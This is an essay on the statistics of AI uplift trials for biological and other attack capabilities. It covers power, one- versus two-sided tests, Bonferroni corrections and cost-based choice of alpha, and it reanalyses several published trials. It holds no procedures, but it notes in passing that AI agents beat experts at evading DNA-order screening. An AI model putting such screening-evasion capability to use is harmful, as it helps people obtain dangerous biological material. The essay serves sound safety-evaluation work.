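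How a cut-off affects power also depends on how reliable the scores are. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* used simulations based on a scale for patients' response to lithium. When scores were reliable at only one end, a cut-off near that end preserved more power than the full scale. OpenAI's low scores may also have been less reliable than its high ones, since a knowledgeable person could lose most of the points through one early mistake.

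Marcus objects that thresholds throw away information and that nobody knows how a threshold in an experiment relates to real-world danger. OpenAI's participants worked alone for a few hours, while attackers could work in a team for months and learn from their mistakes. Someone who scored 6 in the experiment might get much further under those conditions. This weakens the case for treating 8 as the line between harmless and dangerous, but high scores may still matter more than low ones.

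OpenAI reduced the loss by also counting how many of the five tasks each person passed and comparing the totals. For experts, the effect sizes at cut-offs of 7 and 8 were "moderately large", though not statistically significant. Cut-offs of 9 and 10 provided little information because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation.

Researchers can also estimate the pass rates from the full scores. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* describes how to calculate the share of people beyond a cut-off from the mean and standard deviation. This lets researchers report a difference in pass rates as precisely as a difference in averages. In the worked example, they could report a rise from 10% to 22% and keep the power of the full scores. But the method assumes a shape for the distribution, and a bell curve would be wrong if the AI model raised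 a few people to top scores and left everyone else's scores unchanged.

*Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that statistical analysis does not require categories, even though decisions may. A developer can therefore set a pass mark for deciding when to act and still test the full scores for uplift. If passing is what matters, the pass rate can be the primary outcome, but the study then needs enough people to detect a change in it. The researchers also have to fix the pass mark before they see the scores, because trying several and keeping the one with the smallest p-value raises the false-alarm rate, while keeping the one with the largest hides uplift.

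## Analysis choices in uplift trials since the OpenAI study

The choice between a z-test and Fisher's exact test changed one result in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site used one-sided tests, as OpenAI had, but unlike OpenAI it named a primary outcome in advance and did not correct for its other tests.

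### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques they would need. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no protocols. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. The 77 people in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group produced them.

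After a warm-up exercise in measuring liquids, participants tried to keep human cells growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. The primary outcome was success at all three of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that someone who fails at any of them cannot build a virus from start to finish.

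The four secondary outcomes were the success rates on the individual tasks after the warm-up. Hong and colleagues tested each at the 0.05 level without correction, which Rubin would call individual testing. They argued that a correction would be "overly conservative" because each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill.

Among people with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.759, and the z-test gives 0.64 one-sided and 0.72 two-sided. Because the group with models did slightly worse, no choice of test could have shown uplift, and a correction would only have made the threshold stricter.

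The result is still weak evidence against a moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates that would have produced about 45 completions, but there were only nine. Fisher's test would have shown significant uplift only if the model group had at least eight of the nine.

The trial had an estimated 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. A tripling is close to the difference the researchers had planned for. A normal approximation for the z-test gives similar figures. Fisher's test would have had less power, roughly 25% for a doubling.

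Forecasters also expected more successes than the trial recorded. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, compared with the 7% who did. The trial lost more statistical power from misjudging the success rate than from switching to Fisher's test.

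### One borderline result

In cell culture, 53 of the 77 people with models succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of the 76 without (55.3%). Fisher's test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.059, so Hong and colleagues reported no significant difference. Their preregistration had specified a one-sided z-test, which gives a different answer on the same counts:

1. Together, 95 of the 153 people succeeded, or 62.1%.
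2. If both groups had that success rate, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.621 × 0.379 × (1/77 + 1/76)), or 0.078.
3. The observed difference is 0.136, which is 1.73 standard errors above zero. The one-sided p-value is about 0.042.

Hong and colleagues replaced the z-test with Fisher's test because successes were rare. That is a good reason for the primary outcome, which had nine successes, but it doesn't apply to cell culture, which had 95 successes and 58 failures. Using one test for every outcome is ordinary practice, though, and the analysts chose Fisher's test before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have known which group the change would favor. Before unblinding, they also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the amount of DNA they could supply had limited how much virus anyone could produce.

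The paper does not spell out whether the preregistered z-test covered the secondary outcomes as well as the primary one. The 0.042 is therefore a check on how fragile the result is, and may not be what the original plan would have produced. Other reasonable analyses of the same task also fall on both sides of 0.05:

| Analysis of cell culture | P-value | Significant at 0.05? | Significant at 0.0125? |
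|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, one-sided (as reported) | 0.059 | No | No |
| Mid-p, one-sided | 0.044 | Yes | No |
| Z-test, one-sided | 0.042 | Yes | No |
| Z-test, two-sided | 0.084 | No | No |
| Fisher, one-sided, regular attenders only | 0.025 | Yes | No |

One participant's outcome could have changed whether the result was statistically significant. Fisher's test would have given a p-value of about 0.042 with one more success in the model group, and the z-test would have given about 0.06 with one fewer.

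The last row covers the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished every task early. Leaving out the others can bias the comparison if model access affected who kept coming, but there is little sign of that, since the internet group lost 12 people and the model group lost 13.

The threshold of 0.0125 applies a Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes, and none of these analyses meets it. The trial did not need that correction under Rubin's reasoning, because a claim about cell culture rests on one test. It probably did under the emphasis rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, because the paper's abstract highlights cell culture as the most notable of the tasks and might well have highlighted virus production instead if that had produced the smallest p-value.

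The time people took provides somewhat stronger evidence, and it preserves more information than a pass mark. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and a one-sided test comparing the two groups' success over time gives a p-value of 0.012. This is borderline after correction, since it passes the threshold of 0.0125 for four tasks but fails the threshold of 0.01 for the four tasks plus the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had also labelled the analysis of time as exploratory. Heavier users did not do significantly better, though they might be expected to if models helped. That estimate is very uncertain.

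The size of the difference is more useful for safety decisions than any of these verdicts. The group with models had a success rate 13.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 28.1. The data are compatible with both no help and a large improvement in one basic skill.

### Combining the tasks

Success rates were higher with models on four of the five tasks, including the warm-up. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, people with models completed 21 of the steps more often than people without models. This resembles Marcus's five coin flips, but the same objection applies more strongly because nobody could reach the last step of a task without completing the earlier ones, so one early advantage could be counted many times.

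A statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks is a better way to combine the evidence, and Hong and colleagues fitted one after seeing the data. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and its starting assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range and about an 86% probability of being above 1.

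For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the individual tasks, where people with AI mostly did better. That is sensible if help with one task predicts help with another. Cloning gives reason to doubt this, because the AI models often gave people incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and slightly fewer people succeeded at it with AI than without.

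Hong and colleagues emphasize that the interval excludes effects larger than 2.6-fold. But they designed the trial to detect a rise from 19% to 40%, a ratio of about 2.1, and the interval does not rule out an effect of that size.

### A result that no correction could remove

Also in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial with a very different result. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

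The 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio. The paper reports a gain of about fourfold on its most extreme task set, and an average ratio of accuracies could not be larger than the largest ratio. If people without models got 20% of answers right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean people with models got about 51% right, roughly two and a half times as many.

This result is far from borderline. Analysts work with odds ratios on a logarithmic scale, where this interval implies a standard error of about 0.245. The estimate is therefore 5.8 standard errors above no effect, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 6 in a billion. The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests.

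At that size, design flaws are a bigger concern than chance, and no correction protects against them. Ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed order instead of a random one. The interval is right only if the analysis accounted for the similarity between answers from the same person. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few people found some of the questions online. These problems could have inflated the estimate, but they seem unlikely to account for all of it.

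The two trials used AI models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference between their results probably comes mostly from the tasks. The computer-based problems required answers and code, which language models can produce, and the models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, people had to use their hands, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

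### When conventions change the verdict

In a single one-sided test at 0.05, a result is significant if it is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. With two-sided tests and a Bonferroni correction for 50 comparisons, the threshold is 3.29. Apart from small differences between tests, the choice of convention can affect whether a result is significant only if the result falls between those two thresholds. The primary outcome of the Active Site trial was below zero, and the computer-based result was 5.8 standard errors above it. The cell-culture result, at 1.73, was just inside the range.

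However, borderline results are common in small studies. In the worked example, with a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations, about half of all studies with 25 people per group would produce a z-score between 1.645 and 3.29, compared with about 4% of studies with 200 per group. People could argue over OpenAI's correction largely because its groups were small.

### Other trials

RAND, a research organisation, published a study in the same month as OpenAI's. According to Walsh, RAND recruited 15 teams of three to play attackers planning a biological attack. All the teams had internet access, and some also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Judges scored the plans, and the difference between teams with and without chatbots had a p-value of 0.64. The study's published summaries don't report the test's sidedness, its alpha or any correction for multiple comparisons, but none of these could have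 made the result significant.

Because members of a team worked together, RAND had 15 independent results to compare, not 45. Even if it had divided the teams as evenly as possible, a one-sided test at 0.05 would have had 80% power only for effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Teams also varied widely. One extra team experienced with language models scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding ordinary teams, and RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Walsh thinks RAND overstated its result when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack.

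*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a Los Alamos pilot study, used no significance test. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Fisher's test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.26. With groups of five, no gap smaller than four successes can be significant at 0.05, so a test would have added very little.

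They suggest basing the sample size on how persistent an attacker would be, instead of on a power calculation. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the treatment group should have about 100 people, because the study should be able to detect help that works about 1% of the time. But if 1% of people succeed, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success.

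The pilot paper also argues that nobody yet needs a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. That was a fair description of the pilot itself, but Amazon has since used a trial to help decide what safeguards a model needed before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes that trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a pre-release model, some worked without it, and a crossover group wrote plans without it on the first day and revised them with it on the second.

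Amazon counted the model as giving material uplift only if at least one measure of plan quality met all of these conditions:

- The difference was significant at 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction, using tests that compare ranks.
- The average improved by at least 10% of the measure's range.
- Both of these were true for new plans and also for revised ones.

The stated rule does not specify whether the tests were one-sided or two-sided, or how many comparisons were made. Amazon reports significant changes in opposite directions in at least one type of attack, which suggests two-sided tests. The number of comparisons was probably large, since the paper lists measures that add up to 29 for a biological plan with five graded steps. For new biological plans, Amazon compared 49 people who had the model with 90 who did not. With those group sizes, a single one-sided test at 0.05 would have about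 88% power to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, and dividing alpha by 29 would reduce the power to about 46%.

A minimum improvement is useful because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large trial. But the minimum applies to the observed improvement, so if the true improvement is exactly at the minimum of 10% of the range, the observed one will fall short about half the time, however many people take part. Requiring the result twice, for new and revised plans, makes a miss even more likely.

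Even so, Amazon found material uplift for radiological attacks, though none for biological ones. It then retrained the model, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The retest used a rule that can easily miss real uplift, so passing it is weaker evidence of safety than passing an equivalence test would have been.

The newest trial had only 20 participants. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares two groups of novices planning how to reconstruct a virus, one using a new model called Beam and the other using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the report warns that one outlier strongly influenced the result. If the groups were the same size, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would have had about 30% power to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

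The report nevertheless concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The comparison cannot support that, because two models that help equally would also show no difference. Low scores for everyone's plans might support it, but that would be a judgement about the plans' quality, not a result of the significance test. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 does make sense for the narrower question of how much risk Beam would add to what people can already get.

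The table lists the trials by year of publication. Dashes mark details that the cited descriptions leave out.

| Trial | Sample | Sidedness and alpha | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | — | — | Not significant (p = 0.64) |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | No test | No test | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 on first attempt |
| Eight-week laboratory trial, 2026 | 153 novices | One-sided, 0.05 | None for secondary outcomes | Primary outcome not significant (p = 0.759) |
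| Computer-based tasks, 2026 | 57 novices | 95% confidence interval | — | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Amazon, 2026 | 527 non-experts | 0.05, sidedness not stated | Bonferroni, plus a minimum improvement | Material uplift for radiological attacks only |
| Beam, 2026 | 20 novices | — | — | Not significant |

Most of the null results come from trials too small to detect anything but a very large effect, and the trial with the strictest rule in the table found uplift. Correction for multiple comparisons is therefore not the main reason for null results in this field.

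Developers have also acted on small trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level, AI Safety Level 3. They note that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as 8 to 10 people. A developer willing to add safeguards based on an estimate does not have to wait for a trial large enough to reach statistical significance.

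### How capable models are now

The older null results come from tests of models that are now out of date. RAND tested chatbots from the summer of 2023, and participants in the Active Site trial used models from the summer of 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the September 2026 review, reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments, evading screening of DNA orders and automating laboratory work.

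Cloning illustrates the change. In the Active Site trial, it was the only task on which fewer people succeeded with models than without them. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* reported that GPT-5 had improved the efficiency of a cloning protocol 79-fold. That experiment tested what the model could contribute to a working laboratory, so it does not show that a novice could use the same ideas.

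Developers' ratings reflect this rise in capability. In 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" and Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 to Claude Opus 4, and more capable models have followed. A high rating and a null result can come from the same trial. Amazon's experts judged that 19% of the model-assisted biological plans contained expert-level instruction or better, nearly twice the 10% threshold for concern that Amazon had set. The comparison with people who had only the internet, however, showed no material biological uplift.

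## How strict the significance threshold should be when a miss is costly

The Active Site and Amazon trials both started from the conventional alpha of 0.05. Some statisticians want a threshold ten times stricter for new claims. Others want researchers to base the threshold on how much harm each kind of error would do. If a miss does more harm than a false alarm, as OpenAI suggested it might, the second approach can lead to a threshold much looser than 0.05.

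### The case for 0.005

Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed lowering the default threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005 in two-sided tests. They argue that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence, as measured by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it does not. Under reasonable assumptions about the effect's size, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4, while 0.005 corresponds to about 14 to 26. If researchers test ten false hypotheses for every true one, a result at exactly 0.05 still leaves odds of about 3 to 1 that there is no effect.

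Another concern is how many published discoveries are false. Suppose researchers run 1,100 studies like the one in the worked example, with 25 people per group. The model gives an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations in 100 of them and no uplift in the other 1,000.

| Threshold | Real uplifts detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided 0.05 | 55 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 | 48% |
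| Two-sided 0.005 | 15 of 100 | 2 or 3 of 1,000 | 14% |

The stricter threshold makes an alarm much more believable. It prevents nearly 50 false alarms but misses 40 more real uplifts, a tradeoff that might suit academic publishing better than safety decisions.

The ten-to-one ratio comes largely from psychology and is probably too pessimistic for new AI models. The computer-based trial and Amazon's trial both found uplift, and developers now rate their own models as highly capable in biology. If half the models gave uplift, only about 8% of alarms at the 0.05 threshold would be false.

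Benjamin and colleagues also cite replication attempts. In psychology, 50% of findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the figures were 85% and 44%, though these come from only 16 studies.

"Redefine Statistical Significance" proposes lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 and answers the objection about misses by calling for larger samples. Keeping 80% power in a two-sided test at 0.005 takes about 70% more people than at 0.05. In the worked example, that is about 107 people per group, more than twice the 50 needed for a one-sided test at 0.05. A study with only 25 people per group would have about 15% power at 0.005.

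Benjamin and colleagues say their proposed threshold of 0.005 sets standards of evidence, "not standards for policy action". They want researchers to call results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive", and they agree that the right threshold depends partly on how serious a false positive is compared with a false negative. Someone who cites them to dismiss a p-value of 0.02 when deciding whether to release a model is using the proposal for a purpose they excluded.

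Kelly and colleagues brought the 0.005 threshold into AI research. They cite the risk of bad precedents, the many choices researchers can make when analysing a trial, and the high stakes of deployment decisions. They allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, but they make no exception for studies of dangerous capabilities.

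Kelly and colleagues' guidelines cover every kind of trial that gives people AI, but the threshold suits studies of productivity and education better than studies of dangerous capabilities. A company that sells a coding assistant wants a trial to find an improvement, so a strict threshold counters the company's bias. The same company wants a trial of biological uplift to find nothing, and a strict threshold makes that result more likely. Kelly and colleagues warn about conflicts of interest when AI companies support studies, but they describe companies with a commercial stake in claims about what AI can do.

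Other parts of the guidelines make the threshold less decisive. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence and to report exact p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals. They also ask researchers to report all harms to users, such as loss of skill, whether or not the differences are significant. Researchers who applied the same principle to dangerous capabilities would have to publish every estimate of uplift, including those that are not significant.

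Uplift studies would have trouble reaching the required sample sizes. Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the likely effect is unknown. Detecting an effect of that size with a two-sided threshold of 0.005 and 80% power takes about 167 to 296 people per group. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed, with 110 people in total, would have about 43% power to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations at this threshold.

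Paskov and colleagues say little about thresholds. They sorted the problems that 16 experts described by the kind of validity each one threatens, using three of the four kinds in a well-known framework. They dropped statistical conclusion validity, which covers power, error rates and multiple tests, because the experts' problems concerned how to define, identify and generalize a causal effect, not how to estimate it statistically.

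The interviews with 16 experts are some evidence that significance thresholds are not practitioners' main concern. If a trial's control group secretly uses AI, the results will be misleading at any threshold. The evidence is limited because only one of the experts worked at an AI company, and the interviews focused more on running studies than on acting on their results.

### Choosing alpha by the cost of errors

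Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) reply to Benjamin and colleagues in *Justify your alpha*. They agree that 0.05 is a poor universal threshold, but object to replacing it with another arbitrary number. They note that the difference in replication rates in psychology has a p-value of 0.015, which is only "suggestive" by the standard it is meant to support. Part of the difference may also come from p-hacking, which produces many results just below 0.05.

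"Justify Your Alpha" predicts that a stricter threshold would lead researchers to neglect replications and people who are hard to recruit, because each study would need a larger sample. It adds that animal researchers must weigh the number of animals they use against the harm a false positive would do. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it limited how many study participants would learn about biological threats.

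Lakens and colleagues want researchers to justify their significance level (alpha) before collecting data, ideally by comparing costs and benefits, and say the best value may be higher or lower than 0.05. Neyman had already advised in 1957 that the level should vary with the circumstances of each problem (quoted in Lakens, 2019).

Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, turned this advice into a procedure. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, then find the alpha that gives the lowest average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for an effect of that size. They can also weight the two rates by how serious each error is.

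Mudge and colleagues applied the procedure to a study of whether tadpoles had recovered in lakes after introduced trout were removed. Eight lakes that had never had fish averaged about 30 tadpoles per 10 metres of shoreline, and three lakes cleared of fish averaged about 10. The p-value was 0.14, and the original study concluded that there was no effect. The best alpha was 0.19 for detecting a large difference, 0.27 for a medium one and 0.32 for a small one, so the result would have been significant at all three thresholds. For a small difference, however, the best alpha still left an average error rate of 44%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

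For an uplift study, the quantity to minimise is the expected cost of error:

Expected cost = P(no uplift) × alpha × cost of a false alarm + P(uplift) × miss rate × cost of a miss

P(uplift) is the probability, before the study, that the model gives uplift. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (Aisbett, 2024) gives the same formula in symbols. In the worked example, we assume that the model gives either no uplift or exactly 0.5 standard deviations of uplift. The best threshold then follows in four steps.

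1. Call the threshold t, measured in standard errors. Alpha is the area above t under a bell curve centred on zero. The miss rate is the area below t under a bell curve centred on 1.77, the study's average result if the uplift is real.
2. Raise t very slightly. Alpha falls in proportion to the height of the first curve at t, and the miss rate rises in proportion to the height of the second.
3. The expected cost is lowest where the saving from fewer false alarms exactly equals the loss from more misses. At that point, the height of the second curve divided by the height of the first equals R, where R = [P(no uplift) × cost of a false alarm] ÷ [P(uplift) × cost of a miss].
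4. For bell curves, the ratio of the heights is e^(1.77t − 1.77²/2). Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives t = 1.77/2 + ln(R)/1.77.

If uplift is as likely as not and the two errors are equally serious, R is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The best threshold is 0.88 standard errors, halfway between the two curves, and alpha and the miss rate are both about 0.19. If a test has no such formula, a computer can try one alpha after another until the average error stops falling. *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies* sets out this search in five steps.

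### What common thresholds imply

The formula can also be used in reverse to find how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false positive, for a given threshold to be the best choice. The table assumes 25 people per group and even odds of uplift.

| Test | False alarms | Misses | Best choice if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided 0.001 | 0.1% | 91% | a false alarm is 49 times as costly as a miss |
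| Two-sided 0.005 | 0.25% | 85% | a false alarm is 30 times as costly |
| Two-sided 0.05 | 2.5% | 58% | a false alarm is 7 times as costly |
| One-sided 0.05 | 5% | 45% | a false alarm is 4 times as costly |
| One-sided 0.19 | 19% | 19% | the two are equally costly |
| Reversed test at 0.05 | 45% | 5% | a miss is 4 times as costly |

The false-alarm rates for the two-sided tests count only findings of uplift. In the last row, the null hypothesis is an uplift of 0.5, and researchers declare the model safe only if the data rule that out. According to Aisbett, Neyman recommended reversing the test like this when misses are the more serious error, because researchers control the false-alarm rate better than the miss rate. In the worked example, the reversal shifts the fourfold weight from false alarms to misses.

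If OpenAI corrected for 50 tests, it used an alpha of 0.001 for each. Taken individually, each test suits someone who considers a false alarm 49 times as costly as a miss, which is close to the opposite of what OpenAI wrote about the two errors. But low odds of uplift have the same effect on R as costly false alarms. With one real effect for every ten tests without one, an alpha of 0.001 implies that a false alarm is about five times as costly as a miss. An analyst could reasonably expect most of 50 comparisons, including ratings of difficulty, to show no real effect, but this defence of the strict threshold is much less convincing for total accuracy.

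The best alpha depends as much on sample size as on how bad each kind of error is. With 200 people per group, and a miss and a false positive equally bad, it is about 0.006, so Benjamin and colleagues' threshold would be nearly right for a study of that size. With a large sample, researchers can use a strict threshold and still rarely miss an effect of 0.5. Mudge and colleagues found the same pattern in a study of 43 men that related gene activity to aerobic fitness. If only a very strong relationship mattered, the best alpha was about 0.00003, and the study's p-value of 0.0012 would no longer be significant.

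Kelly and colleagues make an exception for very large trials, where the threshold should be stricter. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and the odds that there is a real uplift are even, the best alpha with 1,000 people per group is about 0.013, even if the smallest uplift of concern is only 0.2 standard deviations. The trials that need a looser threshold are those with 20 or 50 participants.

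### Whether scientists should weigh the costs

Many scientists would object that the harm from a mistake has no bearing on whether a model gives uplift. Philosophers have debated this objection since the late 1940s. The debate turns on what the philosopher Carl Hempel named "inductive risk" in 1965, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that scientists can't avoid weighing the harm:

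1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to be mistaken.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner argues that people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. In statistics, he says, choosing the significance level involves a value judgement. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists demanded, before the first atomic test, for the hypothesis that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

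The claim that an AI model gives no dangerous uplift resembles Rudner's example of the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. Wrongly accepting either claim could lead to deaths, so Rudner would require strong evidence before accepting it. In a standard uplift study, though, "no uplift" is the null hypothesis, which researchers reject only if they find strong evidence against it.

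The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in 1956, arguing that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes Ernan McMullin's similar view that only those who apply a theory should weigh the consequences of its being wrong.

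Jeffrey's approach works well in the worked example, where it leads to a decision without an alpha. A non-significant difference of 0.4 standard deviations is about 2.6 times as probable if the uplift is 0.5 as if it is zero. Someone who started at even odds should now put the chance of uplift at 72%, and someone who started at 1 to 10 should put it at 20%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth acting on any probability above about 9%, so both should act.

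A p-value alone isn't enough for that calculation, because the analyst also has to supply starting odds, and people will disagree about those. Reporting the estimate and its confidence interval at least lets readers use their own odds.

Rudner had anticipated the objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This reply seems weak, because a scientist can report a probability with a margin of error and revise it later, without treating the model as safe or dangerous. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, says that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

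Douglas replies more convincingly that scientists make judgements that carry inductive risk long before they calculate a probability, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Decision-makers never see most of these judgements, so they can't weigh the consequences. For example, OpenAI's strict scoring of participants who made an early mistake made misses more likely, and a reader given only the final probability could not have corrected for it.

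Douglas also argues that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable harm when those statements are wrong. For example, news reports presented OpenAI's "at most a mild uplift" as no added risk. The division of labour that Jeffrey wanted is even harder to maintain when a developer tests its own model, because the same company reports the evidence and makes the decision.

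### If a miss is ten times as costly

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and uplift is as likely as not. Then R is 0.1, and the formula gives a threshold of −0.42 standard errors and an alpha of about 0.66. The study would miss a real uplift of 0.5 standard deviations only 1.4% of the time, but it would flag about two out of three harmless models. It would flag a model even if people using it scored up to 0.12 standard deviations worse than people without it.

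The arithmetic is right for a study this small, even though the result sounds absurd. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and a miss as a loss of 10, the average loss at this threshold is 0.40 units. It would be 0.50 if every model were treated as dangerous without a study, and 2.28 with a one-sided test at 0.05. A developer who accepted these loss values would therefore do better to restrict every model without a study than to run the study and test at 0.05.

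With 25 people per group, the data are simply too weak to overturn a strong reason for caution. Larger samples bring the best alpha back to familiar levels:

| People per group | Equal costs | Miss 10 times as costly | Miss 1,000 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.19 | 0.66 | over 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Someone who thinks a missed uplift could contribute to a pandemic might choose the last column, or an even higher ratio. With 25 people per group, the test would then flag the model almost every time, so the study could not affect the decision. With 200 per group, the test would clear 87% of harmless models.

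The formula is very sensitive to its inputs. Aisbett's best alpha for trials of a Covid drug ranged from almost zero to 0.36 depending on how effective such drugs were assumed to be, even with costs fixed at $707 for a course of treatment and $40,000 for a hospital stay. Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, likewise found that 0.05 is about right in some realistic settings and wrong in others. Nobody has comparable figures for the cost of a missed biological threat. Mudge and colleagues recommend treating false positives and misses as equally costly unless there is a strong reason not to, which gives an alpha of 0.19 in the worked example. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that there are some trade-offs in scientific research that no formal method can resolve.

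### False alarms, credibility and incentives

A false alarm can delay a useful model or lead to filters that block legitimate questions from biologists. It also makes the next alarm less believable. If the probability of uplift starts at 50%, an alarm from a one-sided test at 0.05 raises it to 92%. With alpha at 0.66, an alarm raises it only to 60%, so people would have good reason to ignore it.

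The extra sensitivity of a looser threshold is wasted if decision-makers learn to ignore the alarms. Suppose they ignore half the alarms from the test at 0.66. A dangerous model would then prompt action 49% of the time, compared with 55% for a test at 0.05 whose alarms everyone takes seriously. The expected-cost formula leaves this out because it treats each study separately.

A null result is weaker evidence of safety when the threshold is strict. If the probability of uplift is 50% before a study, it falls only to 46% after the study finds no significant uplift at a two-sided threshold of 0.005. It falls to 32% at a one-sided threshold of 0.05, and to 4% at 0.66. Loosening the threshold makes a null result more informative and a significant result less so. A developer that wants well-informed readers to accept a null result as evidence of safety therefore has a reason to prefer a loose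 threshold.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the developer responds to it. Withholding a model is expensive, but closer monitoring or a second study may not be. Aisbett proposes testing at several significance thresholds and attaching a different decision to each. In one of her examples, the sponsor of a study of diets for overweight dogs would approach local vets if the result was significant at 0.05, and would manufacture a new product only if it was significant at 0.001. A developer could similarly commit to extra monitoring at 0.20, stronger safeguards at 0.05 and withholding the model at 0.005. Aisbett's calculations suggest that this approach avoids the worst errors of a badly chosen single threshold, although it leads to greater losses than the best single threshold would.

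Developers may weigh misses and false alarms differently from the public. A developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm through lost sales, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. Suppose a miss does ten times as much harm to society as a false alarm, but the developer bears all of the harm from the false alarm and one fortieth of the harm from the miss. A false alarm is then four times as harmful to the developer as a miss, and the developer's best threshold in the worked example is almost exactly the conventional 0.05.

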